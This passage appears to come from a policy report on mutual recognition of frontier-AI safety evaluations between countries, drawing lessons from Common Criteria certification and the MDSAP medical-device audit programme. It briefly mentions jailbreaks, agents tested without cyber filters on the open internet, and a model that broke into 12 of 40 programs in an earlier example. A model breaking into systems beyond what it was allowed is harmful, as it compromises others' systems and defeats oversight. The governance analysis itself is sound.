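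It is also unclear how much security buyers get for the money. Participants told GAO that evaluations had uncovered flaws and led vendors to fix them, but GAO found that nobody had measured how effective the process was overall. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of certified products, points to critical vulnerabilities in products with high assurance levels. Patel cites a certified device for entering bank PINs that researchers defeated with a small hole and a paperclip.

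One problem is that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory and also drafts the Security Target, which defines what the laboratory evaluates. The vendor can therefore get a genuine certificate for a product whose most-used features nobody tested. AI audits with a narrow scope carry the same risk.

### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) examines manufacturers rather than their products. One auditing organisation checks how a company designs, produces and monitors its devices, and several regulators use the same report. Without the programme, a company that makes insulin pumps might face a separate inspection from the regulator of every country where it sells them.

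The US Food and Drug Administration's page *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists five full members: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. They ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016 and then made the programme permanent.

The manufacturer pays its auditor and must choose it from organisations that the regulators have recognised. The regulators inspect each organisation's offices and records, and accompany its auditors on visits to manufacturers. They learn more this way than from finished reports alone, because they can notice a question that the auditor should have asked. European regulators may soon observe audits too. MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026) invites companies to let them attend audits that cover both MDSAP and EU rules.

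Auditors in all five countries use the same rules to grade each failure from 1 to 5. The starting grade depends on how directly the broken requirement affects the device and whether auditors have found the same failure before.

| Effect of the requirement on the device | First failure | Repeated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, such as staff training | 1 | 2 |
| Direct, such as control of production | 3 | 4 |

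The auditor adds one point if the company had no documented procedure for meeting the requirement, and another if faulty devices reached the market, but the grade is capped at 5. A first failure in controlling production would normally get a 3. It would get a 5 if the pump maker had no procedure and had already sold faulty pumps. The most serious grades trigger an early warning to the regulators before the full report.

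Each regulator decides how to respond to the grade. Canada requires the audit for every class of device except the lowest-risk one (Chen, 2026, *MDSAP Audit Preparation Guide*). The FDA may accept the report in place of a routine inspection, but it can still send its own inspectors when it suspects a problem, and it always inspects for compliance with certain radiation rules. Each country also decides whether a device can go on sale.

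Other countries can join in stages. Affiliates, which include Kenya, South Korea and, since September 2025, Malaysia, can use the reports without helping to run the programme. After three years, an affiliate can apply to become an observer, as the EU, Singapore and the UK already are. Apart from the World Health Organization, MDSAP admits only regulators with the legal power to control the sale or use of devices and enforce the rules.

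MDSAP is much less public than the Common Criteria. A buyer can look up a certified firewall, but the regulators do not publish a list of the manufacturers in MDSAP, according to an FDA question-and-answer document. This is reasonable for a system meant to inform regulators, but a similar system for frontier AI would leave out customers and the public, who also want to know whether a model is safe.

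### What doesn't carry over to frontier models

Both schemes work best when products change slowly. A nine-month laboratory evaluation of GPT-5.5 that began when OpenAI released the model in April 2026 would have finished in January 2027, after OpenAI had released several newer models. Developers can also change their filters within a week, so a developer that quickly fixed a jailbreak would then be deploying a version that had not been certified.

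Patel discusses certifying the process that produces software and testing only a sample of versions, but notes that no workable scheme for this exists yet. MDSAP offers a partial model, because manufacturers can change their devices between audits as long as they control the changes properly. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, review major events such as a new release when they happen, and use software to watch for changes in between. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's RTAU, warns that a more detailed certificate may have to expire sooner.

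A second difficulty is that nobody has agreed on the requirements. An evaluator can check twelve encryption options one at a time, but Patel doubts that anyone knows how to write a comparable requirement for a machine-learning component. People discover such a component's typical failures by using and attacking it, and can't list them all beforehand. The MDSAP grades have the same limitation. An auditor could easily use them for a developer that kept no record of who approved a release, especially if this had happened before, but they would not help the auditor decide how serious it is that a model broke into 12 of the 40 programs in the earlier example.

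The savings from shared testing depend on the number of companies too. If 1,000 device makers each faced five inspections, one shared audit per company would avoid 4,000 inspections. If six AI developers each faced tests by ten countries, sharing would avoid only 54 tests. Six clients are also too few to support many competing laboratories.

But those 54 tests would be unusually burdensome, because each would take up scarce experts and give another group access to an unreleased model. Having few developers also makes supervision easier, since officials could watch every audit instead of a sample.

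The concentration of developers in two countries may be a bigger problem. IT vendors and device makers are spread across many countries, so most regulators rely on each other. With frontier models, most countries would accept American results and have few of their own to offer. The UK could offer its testing expertise, but a country with neither developers nor a strong institute would have little influence over how the tests worked.

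### What could carry over

Countries could start by reviewing one another's testers. British evaluators might visit CAISI during a test, read its logs and question its staff. They would not need their own copy of the model. They would learn less than if they ran the test themselves, because CAISI would still choose the methods. But they could judge its competence, security and record-keeping, which change more slowly than the models. Such visits would also help the host. For example, an outsider at UK AISI in July might have asked why agents without cyber filters had open internet access.

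A common report format would be useful even while countries disagree about requirements. It could have fixed headings for the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the test settings, the time available and anything the developer withheld. Testers should also report which areas they tested only lightly. Patel complains that a Common Criteria evaluation produces this kind of detail, but most buyers see only the word "certified". Missing the detail is riskier with AI, since a score can depend heavily on the prompts, as it did in the Network's first joint exercise.

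To exchange full reports, governments would have to trust one another with secrets. The EU could not at first become a full member of MDSAP because each pair of participants needed a confidentiality agreement, according to FDAnews' *EU to Observe IMDRF Single Audit Program*. Five members need 10 agreements, and the Network's ten members would need 45. A single agreement among all ten would be simpler, though the member most worried about leaks would probably set its terms.

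Leaving the final decision to each country would make the arrangement easier to accept. The EU could restrict a model based on a report that the US government found reassuring, and neither would have to adopt the other's view of acceptable risk. But many countries have no such decision to make. UK AISI cannot block a model, so it would not meet MDSAP's rule that members need enforcement powers.

Recognition could begin with a limit like the CCRA's. All ten members of the Network could accept one another's results on tests with fixed tasks, settings and scoring. For white-box assessments, which depend much more on judgement, each institute could accept results only from institutes whose work it had inspected. But the most capable models need the deepest assessments, so fewer countries would accept the most important results.

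Recognition also requires the country that ran the test to share the results. The US government's cyber tests under the June order are classified, so even British officials who fully trusted the tests could not accept the results unless the US government chose to share them.
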